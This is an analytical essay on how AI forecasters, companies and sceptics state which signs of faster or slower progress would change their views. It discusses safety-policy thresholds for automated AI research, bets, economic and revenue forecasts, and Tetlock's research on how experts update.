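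Their discussion of scaling is more balanced. They think the most informative evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, compared with $100 million to $1 billion when they wrote. If models at that scale handle unfamiliar problems robustly, current methods may be enough to reach AGI. If performance on such problems levels off or stays brittle, the case that AI needs a new design is stronger. This is a slowdown signal with a rough measure and a condition for checking it, but no threshold or date.

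AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that officials should not treat indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to choose in advance and the right response depends on the circumstances. This is a good objection to automatic policy, but a weaker one to signals that forecasters register in advance, because those commit a forecaster only to changing a probability.

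In a footnote, Sarma and colleagues write that two forecasters seemed to have moved towards later dates in late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo from about 2027 to about 2030 and Andrej Karpathy to a decade away for AGI. They call such revisions healthy signs that people are updating on evidence. Kokotajlo's case only partly supports this, because his median was already 2028 and moved later mainly when his group replaced its model. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, were again forecasting a major milestone in 2027.

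The footnote also describes the difference between 2027 and 2030 as having little practical importance. This is hard to reconcile with the warning elsewhere in the review that many preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest timelines are right, since three more years could determine whether they are ready.

### Company thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress is part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic calls a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks. The company revises the policy often, so anyone comparing its judgements over time has to check which version applied. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the third in ten weeks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes.

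The events of November show how much judgement goes into deciding whether a threshold has been met. On the 5th, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On the 9th, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. A day later it told investors that it had decided the threshold was met. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models.

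Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. But the second is partly a forecast. If the next models disappoint, Anthropic will lose part of its reason for the decision. Its statement to investors doesn't name any result that would reverse the decision.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set similar thresholds, though they may have changed the wording since 2025. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set a "High" threshold, which called for stronger security, at a model as useful to each of its researchers as a very good mid-career engineering assistant. It set a "Critical" threshold at fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further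 development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* set one threshold for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, and recommended a level of security for each.

Slower progress would automatically postpone all these measures, because a company doesn't have to act on a threshold until it reaches it. But none of the thresholds described here has a date by which the company expected to reach it, so a slow year in which none is reached gives outsiders no evidence about the company's forecast. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but this condition doesn't depend on progress slowing.

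### Why an alarm can watch one direction

A company can have good reasons to watch only for acceleration. If a precaution would prevent some harm, it is worth taking when

probability of the harm > cost of the precaution ÷ size of the harm

Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that its next model will need stronger security, and a disappointing year lowers this to 20%. If lacking that security when it is needed would be 20 times as bad as the burden of adding it, the company should add it at any probability above 5%, so it should keep the precaution at 20%. Sarma and colleagues reason similarly when they advise officials to base security measures on the shorter of the plausible timelines.

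They also give reasons not to take this too far. Precautions take money and time, can favour large companies over small ones, and may delay useful defences. If the possible harm is large enough, the same formula can justify almost any expense. So a company still needs a way to lift a precaution once the danger has become remote, even if one slow year is not enough to justify lifting it.

The same features make the alarm a poor forecast. An alarm that goes off at a 5% chance will usually be false, so it does not mean the event is likely. Silence is also hard to interpret. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic announced only in November that it had met it. Anyone who took those four months of silence as a sign of slow progress would have been misled, since METR found at about the same time that the company's progress had nearly doubled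 in speed.

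## Forecasts of slow progress and gradual impact

People who expect slow progress or modest effects can also leave out deadlines and explain away unwelcome results. They should say in advance which signs of faster progress would lead them to move their dates earlier or expect larger effects. Some have done so through bets and dated predictions, but the most influential forecast of gradual change is much less specific.

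### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They separate progress in AI methods from application development and adoption, because each has its own limit on how fast it can happen. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because the practice had to be done safely on real roads.

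Applications can also fail in ways that tests don't reveal. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that input can't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the condition.

Measuring adoption by the number of users makes it look faster than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

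Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed the public in August 2025, which they found strange. They explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore give both a weak model and a breakthrough a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning that neither is a reason to adopt or abandon their view.

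Ruling out capability results as a test of the theory is at least even-handed, since anyone who took GPT-5 as confirmation should have taken Claude Opus 4.6 as a refutation six months later. But the theory then needs some other test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis may look "almost tautological" to people who share their assumptions, and they give no probabilities. Asked by the *AI 2027* team what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, partly because they think the outcome depends on political and institutional choices.

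Narayanan prefers to gather many indicators and then judge which worldview fits them best. This suits a theory too broad for a single forecasting question to test. But if both camps choose and weigh the indicators after the fact, each will probably find that its own worldview fits best.

### The prediction about human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does make one testable prediction, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think good human forecasters are already close to the best possible accuracy because much of the remaining error comes from chance. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

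AI forecasters have since caught up with professionals. Ben Wilson reported in December 2026 that, on Metaculus questions from May to August, a team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. AFP reported that AI systems also took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots.

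Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts a tie, but we would also see one if AI were on its way past human forecasters. If the bots stay level with the professionals over the next two years while AI improves at everything else, that would be good evidence for a limit set by chance. If they pull 10 points ahead, the prediction has failed. The two years and 10 points are only suggestions, because the essay sets no date and no margin for "meaningfully". Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the prediction needs to be more precise.

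### What would change Narayanan's mind

Narayanan was more specific in conversation with Ajeya Cotra. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan looked for observations that would separate their views, and he agreed that several would move him:

- a general personal assistant that, by 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights well enough that people would want to use it
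- a reliable agent for shopping or planning a wedding, built by a small team, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell
- a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers had produced almost entirely in the lab
- AI systems inside AI companies that had broad authority to lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money

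The first has a date, now less than four weeks away, but no test for "well enough". In her August scoring, Cotra judged AI far from able to organise a wedding, which is relevant to the second. Outsiders would struggle to check the fourth, but Narayanan supports transparency rules that would let them do so.

Narayanan has since said more about what would not change his mind. In a note on a chart showing how much of Anthropic's work AI does, he predicted that automating 100% of tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden break. People would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He pointed out that AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, and that these companies release software moderately faster but still need engineers.

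This is compatible with his answer to Cotra, because leading a team involves more than completing tasks, but many cases fall in between. For example, if AI ran every project at a company and a person approved the budget once a quarter, readers could not tell whether Narayanan would count that as ordinary automation or as strong evidence against his view.

Narayanan's clearest exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each generation builds a better one. The 2025 essay gave it little space because its authors thought the main obstacles to powerful AI lay outside the technology. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

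The AI Futures Project also makes its forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Narayanan's condition excludes more, because recursive self-improvement is what his opponents predict. If it transformed the economy within a few years, the 2025 forecast would have been wrong, whatever exceptions its authors had added by then. They accepted something close to this in 2025, when they wrote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved.

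In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Repeating the test could give good evidence of acceleration if the researchers stated beforehand how many acceptances would change their forecast, and by how much.

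### Common ground with the *AI 2027* authors

In July 2025, some of the authors on both sides attended a two-day workshop to look for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Asterisk published their joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that November.

| Shared expectation | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
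|---|---|---|
| AI could match or beat experts on all the benchmarks in the main 2025 model reports, and perhaps on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test | 2027 or 2028 | Well advanced |
| AI might still fail to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website | End of 2029 | Open |
| "Strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people can, will probably not have arrived | Start of 2029 | Open, but half the authors now expect faster progress |
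| People will still do most jobs, and AI will not discover new science independently | Early 2029 | First part holds so far; second under strain |

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in the same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so Claude did not find the proof fully independently.

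The flight-booking example was meant to show how long mundane failures might last. The authors compared AI with a travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure but will not send a customer to London instead of Paris. None of them would be very surprised if AI made such mistakes in 2029, so the mistakes would be little evidence for either side. Reliable success much earlier would be more informative, at least for Narayanan, who had told Cotra it would be a big shift.

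The agreement about strong AGI was already fragile. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027*, joined it "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. A year later Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Although that is a different milestone, their views had clearly moved a long way, and the joint article had named no observation that would change them. When a reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view, the authors said they were working on metrics for this.

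### Marcus, Brooks and Karpathy

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022), he and Wadhwa challenged Musk to a bet over Musk's view that AGI might arrive by 2029. Musk did not accept.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a different bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Four are things that ordinary adults might do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two more, writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need expert skill. The other four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries and translating mathematical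 proofs into a form that computers can check.

The bet is clear on most of the five questions. It has a threshold and a deadline, a panel of judges will decide, and both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But the bet is a much weaker test of slow progress, because Marcus would win even if AI scored seven by doing everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do, plus one of the four hardest tasks.

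The stakes are better evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's. Brundage will donate $20,000 if he loses and Marcus $2,000, so the bet is fair to Brundage only if he has at least a 91% chance of winning. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, and the terms include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%. The same page showed a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030. Forecasters can evidently expect Marcus to win and still expect a lot of progress.

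Marcus also makes yearly predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, including one that no system would solve more than four of the bet's tasks that year. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Predictions that something will not happen within a year are usually safe. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in any year should expect "not this year" to be right 90% of the time, and someone who gives it a 1% chance should expect it to be right 99% of the time. A year without AGI should therefore move an observer who is undecided between these two views only from 50% to about 52% in favour of the slower one. Such predictions can also go out of date quickly. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*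 marks this forecast as false, so anyone who bet against it was right, but AI solved one of the problems the following year.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, has kept a longer record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to track them for 32 years. Many have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, so any earlier arrival would prove them wrong. Brooks (2026) notes that his list has fewer specific years from now on, so the record will become less informative just as AI is moving fastest.

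Other sceptics have committed themselves to less. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a forum post, predicts that by then people will broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing. The prediction has a date, but whether it comes true depends on whose acknowledgement counts. After AI agents failed to transform offices in 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that he had had enough of predictions and would concentrate on the effects of existing technology. That is a reasonable choice for a critic, but it leaves readers without a forecast to check.

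Andrej Karpathy's view falls between those of these sceptics and the forecasters of fast progress. In October 2025, he said that AGI was a decade away and that AI agents could not yet learn continually or use computers well enough to replace an employee. These missing abilities could have served as signs of acceleration, but he gave no dates for them.

His view of coding agents changed within months. In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80% of his programming by hand in November and left about 80% of it to agents in December. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming. The post gave no new date for AGI. He may have thought that the other obstacles remained even though agents had become better at coding, but he hadn't said beforehand what would change his date, so nobody can tell whether he should have changed it.

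### Should METR's trend move sceptics at all?

Some critics have argued that METR's time horizons should not change anyone's forecasts. In spring 2025, soon after METR released its graph, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that using the graph to predict what future AI will be able to do was misguided. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, listed what he saw as compounding errors in the method and concluded that "the proper update is zero".

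The claim that METR's results provide zero evidence is very strong, because it requires the same results to be equally likely whether AI is improving quickly or slowly. Errors in the data weaken the evidence but usually don't eliminate it. Suppose an accurate method would have an 80% chance of finding fourfold growth in a year if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Now suppose METR's method is so poor that half the time a coin toss decides whether it finds fourfold growth. The chances become 65% and 30%, and an observer who gave fast progress a 50% chance should still raise that to 68% after seeing fourfold growth.

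Witkin would need to show that the errors are large enough to hide the trend entirely, or that they create it. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human completion times hardly affect the doubling time, which makes this harder to show, but METR's choice of tasks could still be biased.

A stronger objection is that rapid improvement on METR's tasks is weak evidence about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the improvement and still make this objection, because they also expect benchmark scores to rise. In the joint article they predict that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* replies that HCAST, a large part of METR's task collection, is important evidence about the automation of AI research. So METR's trend could reasonably change someone's mind about whether AI will become capable, but hardly about whether capable AI will quickly change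 the economy.

Sceptics who give METR's graph no weight while it rises can't cite it as proof of a plateau if it flattens.

### Productivity and growth

Economists' forecasts are easier to express in numbers but take much longer to test. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. He estimated that AI could profitably take on about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within that time and cut the cost of each by about 14.4%:

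0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

This is less than 0.07 percentage points a year over a decade, which is far too little to see in national statistics, so no plausible productivity figure could confirm the forecast. But a rise of a full percentage point in annual productivity growth, sustained for several years and concentrated in industries that use AI heavily, would refute it well before 2034.

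The two inputs allow an earlier check. Acemoglu got the 14.4% by multiplying labour savings of about 27% by labour's share of costs, a little over half. In August 2024, the source that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for working hours put the possible gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%. The same conversion gives about 0.47% for the top of that range, which would be 70% of Acemoglu's ten-year total in under two years. The bottom converts to 0.07%, which would be about 10% of his total.

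The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. If AI also cut the cost of all that work by 14.4%, the saving Acemoglu assumed, the gain would be about 2.6%, four times his estimate. The comparison is rough, because an hour worked with AI's help is not the same as a task that AI has taken over. Still, adoption close to 18% with savings of that size should lead him to raise his estimate years before the growth statistics are conclusive.

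National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35046, a 2026 survey, put similar questions to economists, AI specialists and forecasters with strong records. The typical economist expected substantial advances in AI but US growth of only about 2.5% a year. Economists expected that if AI surpassed people at many kinds of work by 2030, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to about 55% by 2050, and growth would rise but stay well below 10% a year.

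These forecasts are conditional on a stated level of AI progress, so they separate errors about the technology from errors about its economic effects. If AI reaches that level by 2030, economists who thought this unlikely were wrong about the technology. If employment then barely changes, they were right to doubt that AI would spread quickly, or even overestimated its effects. Respondents disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so the most important part of the forecast also takes the longest to check. An intermediate question, such as one about growth in 2032 if the rapid scenario has come true, could be checked much sooner than one about 2050.

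### OpenAI's revenue and Anthropic's

Revenue figures come out sooner than growth statistics, and in December 2026 they seemed to signal a slowdown. Fortune cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI said it was growing rapidly, and over a longer period it had been. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

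The accounting method matters as much as the period. In September, many outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's usual method gave about $20 billion less. OpenAI would have met a forecaster's threshold of $60 billion for September under the first method but not under the second.

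Even a real pause in OpenAI's sales could have several causes. Customers might have stopped finding new uses for AI, which would suggest that adoption was slowing and support forecasts of gradual impact. The pause would be little evidence of slowing adoption if OpenAI had instead cut prices, run short of computing power, or lost customers to Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $30 billion in spring 2026 and reportedly close to $45 billion by early May.

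Customers switching between the two companies don't affect their combined revenue. The $100 billion that Todd counted in July was less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, so people who expect gradual change can fairly say that AI is still a small part of the economy. A forecaster could use the combined figure as evidence in either direction if it covered at least a year and counted partner sales the same way for both companies.

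In an online discussion in May 2026, one sceptic offered to bet that Anthropic's annualized revenue would not reach $125 billion by the end of the year or $200 billion by 1 June 2027. Revenue had multiplied by 300 over the previous three years, and he chose figures that would roughly continue that growth because he wanted to show that nobody should extrapolate it.

The bet tests that point well but hardly tests whether AI's impact will be gradual. Anthropic reportedly projected revenue of only about $150 billion for 2029, so even people who expected AI to spread very quickly could have agreed with him. A threshold of about $90 billion for June 2027, twice the May 2026 level, would have been more likely to reveal a disagreement between him and them.

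## Whether slowdown signals get less attention, and why

The table shows whether twelve forecasts answer each of the five questions for a slowdown signal, an acceleration signal, both or neither. It covers the prominent cases discussed so far in which someone said, before knowing the result, what observation should change a view of AI's pace or effects. Each row uses the forecast's clearest signal in each direction. The last column shows whether anyone other than the forecaster would decide if the signal had occurred, counting a panel's organisers as outsiders.

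| Forecast | Measure | Threshold | Date | Size of change | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online discussion in 2025, apparently with Kokotajlo | Both | Slowdown only | Both | Neither | Both |
| Greenblatt before GPT-5 | Both | Both | Both | Neither | Both |
| Greenblatt's milestones for 2026 | Both | Acceleration only | Both | Acceleration only | Neither |
| Anthropic | Acceleration only | Acceleration only | Neither | Neither | Neither |
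| RAND's triggers for officials | Both | Acceleration only | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Newman on *AI 2027* | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Wiblin | Acceleration only | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Narayanan's answers to Cotra | Acceleration only | Neither | Acceleration only | Neither | Neither |
| Marcus and Brundage's bet | Acceleration only | Acceleration only | Acceleration only | Neither | Acceleration only |
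| Adversarial collaboration of 2023 | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| METR's pilot survey of 2025 | Acceleration only | Acceleration only | Acceleration only | Acceleration only | Acceleration only |
| Expert panel's ninth survey, 2026 | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |

This comparison covers prominent forecasts, not a random sample, and another reader might fill in some cells differently. It leaves out government scenarios without probabilities, because they contain no forecast to change. It also leaves out Todd's and Cotra's dated predictions, because neither said how a missed prediction would change their larger forecasts. A milestone's failure to arrive by its forecast date does not count as a signal.

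### Fewer signals, vaguer thresholds or smaller changes

The twelve forecasts answer 38 of 60 possible questions about acceleration and 22 of 60 about slowdowns. Most of the gap comes from forecasters who name no slowdown signal. All twelve give at least a rough measure for acceleration, but only seven give one for a slowdown.

There is much less evidence that the slowdown signals forecasters do name are vaguer than their acceleration signals. Of the seven forecasts that name a measure for both, five give a threshold for acceleration and four for a slowdown. Greenblatt's 2026 milestones and the RAND triggers are vaguer about slowdowns, while the online discussion is vaguer about acceleration.

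The table can't show whether forecasters change their forecasts by less when a slowdown signal appears, and the few available numbers don't suggest that they do. In the adversarial collaboration, a collapse in investment would change the worried group's median estimate of catastrophe much more than the discovery of dangerous autonomous abilities would. Greenblatt lowered his forecast after GPT-5 by about as much as he raised it the following spring. Smaller changes after slowdown signals would not necessarily be a mistake, because the rule on balanced expectations requires a smaller change after the more likely result.

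Part of the gap in the table also depends on what people were trying to do. Narayanan and Marcus expect slow progress, so acceleration is the unwelcome result for them, and they named signs of it when their opponents pressed them. Similarly, in the online discussion, a forecaster who had early dates named a slowdown signal when a sceptic pressed them. Anthropic's threshold is a safety alarm, not a forecast. Without those three rows, the count is 30 answers about acceleration and 22 about slowdowns, which halves the gap.

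### Unequal costs

One explanation is that missing an acceleration does more harm than missing a slowdown, and one-sided safety alarms reflect a similar imbalance. Sarma and colleagues add that the two harms are not equally visible. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, everyone will see who failed, but nobody can count the innovations that a badly designed rule prevented.

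If slowdown signals get less attention because missing an acceleration would do more harm, the imbalance should be largest in documents that guide precautions and smallest in forecasts meant only to be accurate. The table roughly fits this pattern. Anthropic and RAND say more about acceleration, while the expert panel's ninth survey treats both directions equally. In their plans for better monitoring, Sarma and colleagues describe the missing tool as early warning of "rapid capability gains", though their indicators include whether larger training runs bring diminishing returns. The pilot survey fits less well, because METR had a safety reason to ask about acceleration but no obvious reason to leave out missed milestones.

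The explanation also implies that people who lose more from a stall than they gain from a boom should watch for slowdowns. A bank that lends money for a data centre is in this position, so loan agreements may be a better place to look for precise slowdown thresholds than essays about AGI.

Unequal costs can justify watching one direction more closely, but they can't justify changing a probability by less than the evidence warrants.

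### Absences and ceilings

Slowdowns may get less attention than breakthroughs because a breakthrough happens on a particular day, while a slowdown is usually a long period in which less happens than people expected. If so, forecasters should describe slowdowns more precisely when a deadline or product launch gives them a date to check. All four slowdown thresholds in the table were tied to such an occasion: a check agreed a year ahead, the release of GPT-5 and two surveys about 2030. This fits the explanation, but anyone careful enough to set a threshold is also likely to set a date.

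The public reaction to GPT-5 is better evidence. Its release was a single event that disappointed people, and many lengthened their forecasts even though progress was fast that year. Progress was much slower between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but no similar event drew attention to it. The two cases aren't fully comparable, though, because nobody could yet see the slower period in METR's data.

Test ceilings cause a different problem, because scores level off as models approach them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a 2020 test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models then clustered in the high 80s. Forecasters who have seen several tests level off like this have good reason to doubt that a flat line shows slowing progress.

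If ceilings were the reason forecasters name fewer slowdown signals, forecasters should prefer slowdown measures that have no maximum, such as investment, which the adversarial collaboration used. But the online discussion and Greenblatt both used METR's time horizon, which was far below its practical ceiling in 2025. A ceiling also hides acceleration, since a good model and a much better one can both score 88%. Ceilings therefore help explain why forecasters dismiss flat results, but not why they name fewer slowdown signals.

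### Dramatic stories and expected plateaus

Authors and audiences may also prefer dramatic news. The best evidence that rewarding drama distorts forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from experts on politics and economics for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that experts overestimated the probability that the status quo would change. The more prominent forecasters were in the media, the more overconfident they tended to be.

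Detailed stories can mislead their authors too. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the outcomes into more detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the probabilities added up to 1.0 for the simple question but to an average of 1.58 for the scenarios, when both totals should have been 1. LeCompte adds that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that this effect was larger when the scenario involved change. A month-by-month story about AI taking over research may therefore seem more likely than it should, and hardly anyone writes such a story about a future in which little changes.

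If audiences reward drama, though, they should also reward news of a dramatic slowdown. They seem to, since the reports of disappointing training runs in late 2024 and the reaction to GPT-5 both got plenty of attention. If this explanation is right, gradual slowdowns should be neglected but dramatic ones should not. Famous forecasters should also be more one-sided than obscure ones, but a table of prominent forecasts can't show whether they are.

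Money may also matter. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. That gives Anthropic a motive to be vague about what a bend in its curve would look like, but it doesn't show that the company acted on that motive. Even without investors, its safety policy would give it a reason to focus on acceleration.

Some forecasters have a theory that makes a plateau unsurprising. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, while newer technologies take over and keep overall progress exponential. On this view, a plateau in one method is almost no evidence of a general slowdown. AI progress in 2024 resembled this pattern, as reasoning models improved rapidly just when larger pretraining runs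 seemed to disappoint. But unless forecasters who hold this view say how long the gap between one curve and the next can last, they can explain away a slowdown of any length.

Some long extrapolations have predicted too much growth and others too little. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%. Use in the United States is now about 92%. Modis had called the figure notional, but forecasts of a slowdown also need a threshold at which they count as wrong.

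### Slowdown signs that misled people

Forecasters may have been right to give slowdown signs little weight. The reports about training runs in late 2024, GPT-5's reception, METR's first trial with developers and the quiet summer of 2026 seemed to suggest slower progress, but faster progress or better measurements soon followed. Todd's scoring found that most forecasters had expected too little progress.

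This pattern is older than the current boom in AI agents. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that compared forecasts of test scores with results from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of math problems. The experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

Frequent false alarms make a sign weaker evidence of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives slow progress a 20% chance, and a certain kind of disappointing news appears in 90% of slow years and 60% of fast ones. On seeing that news, the forecaster should raise the estimate only to 27%. If the news appeared in only 15% of fast years, the estimate should rise to 60%. A forecaster who gives the news little weight in the first case is therefore reasoning correctly.

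But most of those false alarms were based on impressions rather than on measurements that had crossed a threshold. On Greenblatt's estimates, a rule that counted only doubling times longer than seven months would not have signaled a slowdown in either 2024 or 2025. With METR's later data, the rule would have flagged the slow period before GPT-4o, but anyone who then expected the slow pace to continue would have been wrong, because reasoning models arrived within months. A year of slow progress may be a weaker guide to the next year than people assume, and forecasters should allow for that when deciding how far to move their dates.

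The false alarms also come from a short period of mostly fast progress, so they show how often disappointing signs appear in fast years but very little about slow ones. Over a longer period, forecasters have also predicted progress that did not arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts could not be distinguished from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

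A forecaster who thinks a disappointing model release would be very weak evidence of a slowdown can say so beforehand, and has reason to name a result that would be stronger evidence.

### What experts did after stating their rules

Naming a signal helps only if forecasters respond to it as they said they would. Tetlock tested this with experts who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. They rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, for example that a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election.

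Tetlock calculated how far an expert should change their mind from three estimates made in advance: how confident the expert was in their own view, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, he used Bayes' rule to work out how confident the expert should now be, and compared that with how confident the expert said they were.

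He also divided them by thinking style into "hedgehogs," who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes," who combine many smaller ideas and are more willing to doubt themselves. According to LeCompte, the percentages are the share of the required change that each group made.

| Result | Foxes | Hedgehogs |
|---|---|---|
| Their forecast was right | 60% | 80% |
| Their forecast was wrong | 59% | 19% |

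Suppose an expert is 70% confident in a theory that gives an event an 80% chance, while a rival theory gives it 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence should fall to 40%. At Tetlock's average updating rates, a fox would fall to about 52% and a hedgehog only to about 64%. If the event does happen, confidence should rise to 86%, but the fox would reach about 80% and the hedgehog about 83%.

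Foxes adjust their confidence too little in both directions, but the errors nearly cancel out. Before learning anything, hedgehogs can expect to gain about six points of confidence on average. This breaks the rule that forecasters should expect no average change in their confidence. Some hedgehogs did worse than average and became more confident after being wrong.

Experts defended failed forecasts in seven ways. LeCompte lists them, and the AI examples here are invented:

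- **The test was flawed.** METR's tasks don't measure the abilities that matter.
- **An unlikely shock intervened.** A war interrupted the supply of chips.
- **It was a close call.** The horizon grew 3.8-fold, and the threshold was four.
- **The forecast was wrong only about timing.** The Automated Coder is still coming, just later.
- **Nobody can predict such things.** AI progress is too chaotic to forecast.
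- **It was the right mistake.** Preparing too early is better than preparing too late.
- **It was bad luck.** The most promising training run happened to fail.

Any of these defences can be true. The AI Futures Project's condition about deliberate slowdowns is a version of the second, but the group stated it before the result, which is much better than adding it afterwards. "Wrong only about timing" is a weak defence for AI forecasters in particular, because a timeline forecast consists mostly of a date. Forecasters who defend an early date as "the right mistake" confuse a good reason to take precautions with a good reason to believe the date.

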